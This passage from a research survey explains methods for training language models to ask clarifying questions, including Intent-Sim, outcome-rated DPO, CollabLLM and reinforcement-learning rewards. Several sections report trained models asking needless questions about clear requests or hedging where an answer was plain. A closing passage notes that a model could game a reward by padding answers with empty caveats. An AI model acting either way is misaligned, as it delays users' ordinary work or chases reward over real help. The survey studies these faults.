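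However, instructions can't supply a missing detail, such as where the user lives, unless someone knows it. An app can insert the date or the user's location, which nearly eliminated location errors in the test by Okite and colleagues. A model that rewrites "What is the drinking age?" as "What is the drinking age in the United States?" has only stated its default assumption, which helps if the user sees the new wording and can correct it.

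### Deciding, asking, then answering

Zhang and Choi divide responding to an ambiguous request into three stages. The model decides whether it needs clarification, asks a question if it does, and uses the reply to answer. For "Who won the US Open?", a direct answer might be Novak Djokovic. If the model asks which event the user means and she replies "Women's singles", the answer becomes Coco Gauff.

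The researchers tested the first stage separately. To test the second, they used questions and replies that GPT-3.5 wrote with access to the possible meanings, so that badly worded questions would not affect the results.

Their own method for the first stage, Intent-Sim, has the model write a clarifying question and then generate ten possible user replies to it. The semantic entropy of these replies measures the uncertainty about what the user wants.

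In one example, someone asks how many Grammy Awards Whitney Houston has, and the model's question is whether this means awards won or nominations. If 80% of the simulated users mean awards won, the entropy is

−(0.8 log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2) ≈ 0.72 bits

In another example, the model has to translate "There, on the trunk" into French. If 60% of the simulated users mean the back of a car and 40% mean a storage chest, the entropy is 0.97 bits, so this request gets priority for a clarifying question.

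The shares also give a rough estimate of the value of asking. Suppose the model can answer correctly under either meaning. Without asking, it would guess the more common meaning and be right with probability 0.8 for the awards and 0.6 for the trunk. If a mistake does no further harm, the decision rule for clarifying questions favors asking when the burden of asking is at most 0.2 for the awards and 0.4 for the trunk.

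The accuracy of this estimate depends on how well the simulated users match real ones. A model that answers as if every user were American might also simulate ten users who all reply "the United States" to "Which country are you in?" The entropy would then be zero, which would indicate that the model doesn't need to ask.

Intent-Sim ranked requests better than the alternatives in four of six combinations of model and task, but its ranking was right only 50% to 63% of the time. When the researchers allowed GPT-3 to clarify 30% of the factual questions, choosing them with Intent-Sim gave 49% of the benefit of clarifying them all, compared with 30% for choosing at random. But measuring how much the model's answers varied did equally well.

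### Rating a reply by what happens next

Raters who judge one reply at a time never see what a clarifying question leads to. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, therefore rated replies by their outcome:

1. For each question, a model writes six clarifying questions and one direct answer.
2. Simulated users reply to each clarifying question. Each user expects one of the answers that human annotators gave to the original question.
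3. A model answers each user.
4. Each of the seven original replies gets a score equal to the share of users who end up with the answer they expected. If a clarifying question and a direct answer tie, the direct answer wins.
5. Preference training with DPO moves the model towards the replies with higher scores.

Suppose five people ask how long a football match lasts. Three mean association football, which has 90 minutes of normal time, and two mean American football, which has 60. The table compares three replies, assuming the model answers correctly once it knows the sport.

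| First reply | Users satisfied by this reply alone | Users satisfied after one more exchange |
|---|---|---|
| "90 minutes." | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| "Association or American football?" | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| "Men's or women's football?" | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

If raters see only the first reply, they prefer "90 minutes" to a question about which sport the user means or whether the user means men's or women's football. Once they also see the next exchange, they prefer the question about the sport. The question about men's or women's football ties with the direct answer because the model still has to guess the sport, and the tie goes to the direct answer.

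The test used AmbigQA questions and scored the overlap between the model's answers and the ones users expected, with 100 as a perfect score.

| Model | Answers directly | Asks, before preference training | Asks, trained on single-reply ratings | Asks, trained on later outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 21.1 | 25.9 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 24.8 | 31.5 | 30.9 | 36.5 |
| Gemma 7B | 21.1 | 28.8 | 29.5 | 33.9 |

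Training on later outcomes beat training on single-reply ratings by about 4 to 6 points with every model. The two versions, shown in the last two columns, learned from the same candidate questions, and only the ratings differed.

The benefit over answering directly is harder to interpret, because asking for clarification also raised Llama 3's score on unambiguous questions, from 31.2 to 42.9. One possible reason is that the simulated user knew the expected answer, which a real person asking a question usually doesn't. The researchers discarded replies that contained the answer, but the remaining replies could still hint at it.

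The models in the last three columns always ask. The researchers also trained a version that could choose whether to ask. With Llama 3, it asked for clarification on about 57% of the questions and scored 29.1. With Llama 2, its decisions matched human labels of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time. Always asking would have matched about 60%, the share of ambiguous questions in the test. Agreement with the labels is an imperfect measure, though, because a clarifying question only helps if the model can use the reply.

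Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, looked further ahead. For each possible reply, GPT-4o-mini played the user and continued the conversation for a few turns. The researchers scored the resulting conversations with

reward = task success − cost of length + interactivity

The penalty for length rises with the number of tokens, up to 1, and an AI judge rates interactivity from 0 to 1. A reply's reward is the average score of the conversations that follow it.

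In one example, a user wanted a program to split a text file into words. The original Llama 3.1 8B wrote one immediately, adding steps such as removing punctuation. The trained version first asked about the user's preferences. An AI judge rated the immediate program as more helpful because it looked more complete. Both replies scored zero on task success, because the program was wrong and the question contained no program. The reward that accounted for later turns strongly favoured the clarifying question, which led to a program that passed every test.

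On the coding tasks, the trained model had a pass rate of 13.0%, compared with 9.3% for the original model and 11.0% for the original when prompted to ask questions. In mathematics, the accuracies were 16.5%, 11.0% and 12.5%, respectively. Wu and colleagues report an average improvement of 18.5% relative to the best alternative, which amounts to a few percentage points in absolute terms.

They also had 201 people write documents with one of the three versions. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained model, and people finished 10.4% faster than with the original and 15.6% faster than with the prompted version. One participant complained that the prompted version asked the same questions "over and over", and another complained that the trained model asked for information they had already given.

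This evidence is unusually good because most research on training models to ask questions uses simulated users. But participants had to complete at least eight turns, so the study couldn't show whether the questions would make people give up.

### Training on examples of good replies

*It Depends* used DPO without simulating later turns. Its dataset had 1,388 pairs of replies in five languages, nearly all from conversations like the one about the helicopter and the owl. The worse reply in each pair was a mistake by Llama 3.1 8B. The better one came from another model and mentioned only the things that could fly, either in an answer or a clarifying question.

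They then tested Llama on ambiguous questions about other properties, such as "Why is it sweet?" The share of acceptable replies rose from 13.5% to 96.5%. Even when users requested simple language, it rose from 13.8% to 91.6%.

These figures are less impressive than they look, because every clarifying question counted as acceptable. A model that always replied "Which one do you mean?" would have scored 100%. A stricter measure counts only replies that mentioned all the possible referents and nothing else. By this measure, Llama still improved a lot, from about 4% of all replies to 41%.

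The training also helped with words that have several meanings, such as "bat". In French, the share of definitions that indicated the word had more than one meaning rose from 15.2% to 97.9%. In English it was already 97.0% and barely changed, and with simple language it fell slightly.

When the conversation mentioned only one thing that could fly, common sense was enough to settle the question, but the trained model more often asked or hedged instead of answering directly. Only nine of the 1,388 training pairs came from such clear cases, so the model had seen few examples in which asking was unnecessary.

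### Rewarding the right question

In reinforcement learning, a model generates its own conversations, and training makes the ones with higher rewards more likely. Zhao and colleagues used it to reward a model for asking about specific missing details. They had a model remove details from complete problems in mathematics and medicine and list what it had removed. During training, an AI judge compared each reply from the model being trained with the list.

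| What the model did | Reward |
|---|---|
| Answered before the last turn | −2 |
| Asked about nothing on the list | −0.8 |
| Asked about some of the missing details | 0.8 |
| Asked about all of them | 1 |
| Gave a correct answer on the last turn | 1 |
| Gave a wrong answer on the last turn | −1 |
| Was still asking on the last turn | −2 |

Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy on incomplete problems rose from 33.2% to 61.5%. Of the conversations that ended in an answer, the model had first obtained every missing detail in 67.9%, up from 21.4%. In *SpeakRL* (2025), an AI judge also rates clarifying questions, and the paper reports more successful tasks and shorter conversations.

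Li and colleagues measured how much the user's reply helped. For each clarifying question, they calculated

gain = log P(right answer | with the user's reply) − log P(right answer | without it)

The probabilities come from a fixed copy of the model, so the standard doesn't change during training. In one example, a user wants an amount from a table that covers both 2018 and 2019. Asked "Could you provide more context?", the user only restates the request, but asked "Which period are you asking about?", the user gives the year. If knowing the year raises the probability of the right answer from 0.3 to 0.9, the gain is log 3, or about 1.1, whereas if a reply leaves the probability at 0.3, the gain is zero.

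A separate reward taught the model when to ask for clarification. The model gained 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous question and lost 0.3 if it failed to ask about one or asked about a clear question. After training with this reward, Qwen2.5 7B asked for clarification on 87.3% of the ambiguous finance questions. Without it, the model asked on only 17.1%, even though it still earned rewards for useful clarifying questions.

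### Unnecessary questions and new subjects

Training usually made models ask more about complete questions too.

| Study and test | Asked about incomplete questions, before → after | Asked about complete questions, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, questions about a passage | 16.3% → 52.8% | 9.6% → 27.7% |
| Li and colleagues, questions about financial tables | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 26.0% |
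| Zhao and colleagues, tasks for AI agents | 64.7% → 94.1% | 0% → 37.5% |

The percentages in the last row could come from as few as 17 vague tasks and eight clear ones. The reward could also explain the result, because it penalised every answer before the last turn and so gave the model no reason to answer a complete question immediately.

When most requests are clear, a model that asks for clarification on even a moderate share of them can ask many unnecessary questions. About 16% of the questions in the finance dataset are ambiguous. In 100 such questions, the model trained by Li and colleagues would ask about 14 of the 16 ambiguous ones and 22 of the 84 clear ones, so about three in five of its clarifying questions would be unnecessary.

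Models can be trained to be more selective about when they ask clarifying questions, at least in a narrow task. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) tested models on unclear references in dialogue. Before training, they asked questions in 51.9% of the cases that needed none and in only 26.1% of the ambiguous ones. After training, one version asked in every ambiguous case and in none of the clear ones. Training on examples can work better than reinforcement learning. When a case needed three questions, a model trained on examples stopped after the right number 66.7% of the time, compared with 34.2% for one reinforcement learning method.

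It is less clear how well these skills carry over to new subjects. Wu and colleagues trained their model on coding, and without further training it also asked for clarification on many more of the ambiguous questions about a passage. Li and colleagues retrained their model for each of their main tests. Without retraining, it asked for clarification on 5.6% of TriviaQA's quiz questions and 9.4% of those in Natural Questions. Li and colleagues present these low rates as restraint, which is fair for quiz questions. But AmbigQA's annotators found several answers to more than half of the Natural Questions they checked, so the 9.4% rate could also mean the model failed to notice many incomplete questions.

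All these training experiments used fairly small models, mostly with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The methods may work better or be less necessary with the largest models of 2026.

### Naming who an answer is for

Most of this training teaches models to find out which film, year or object the user means. A few methods come closer to teaching them to ask about the population or purpose behind a question. One of the medical problems used by Zhao and colleagues leaves out details including a child's exact age and geographic origin. *Clarify or Answer* (2026), which covers questions about pictures, rewards clarifying questions that contain words such as "country" or "city" when the missing context is a location. CollabLLM's simulated users don't fully state their goal, so the model can benefit from asking about their purpose.

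These methods teach a model to ask about such facts, but none specifically teaches it to name the population or purpose it has assumed when it answers without asking. Some scoring rules even discourage this. Li and colleagues score an answer by its overlap with the stored one. If the stored answer is "21", a reply of "21" scores 1. "In the US, it's 21" contains four extra words, so its precision is 1/5 and its recall is 1, which gives

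2 × (1/5 × 1) / (1/5 + 1) ≈ 0.33

The user gets a more useful answer, but the model gets a third of the reward.

The preference pairs in *It Depends* suggest a way to teach this, because some of the better replies were conditional, such as "If you're referring to a raven, it can fly due to its strong wings". A developer could build similar pairs for questions about health or law, in which the better reply begins "For an adult who isn't pregnant" or "Under Canadian law". The lists of missing details that Zhao and colleagues use could also help, if models were rewarded for stating an assumption about a detail as well as for asking about it.

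Such a reward would need to depend on whether the assumption affects the answer. Otherwise, a model could earn it by adding "for most people" to everything, and a pregnant woman still wouldn't know whether the advice on coffee applies to her.
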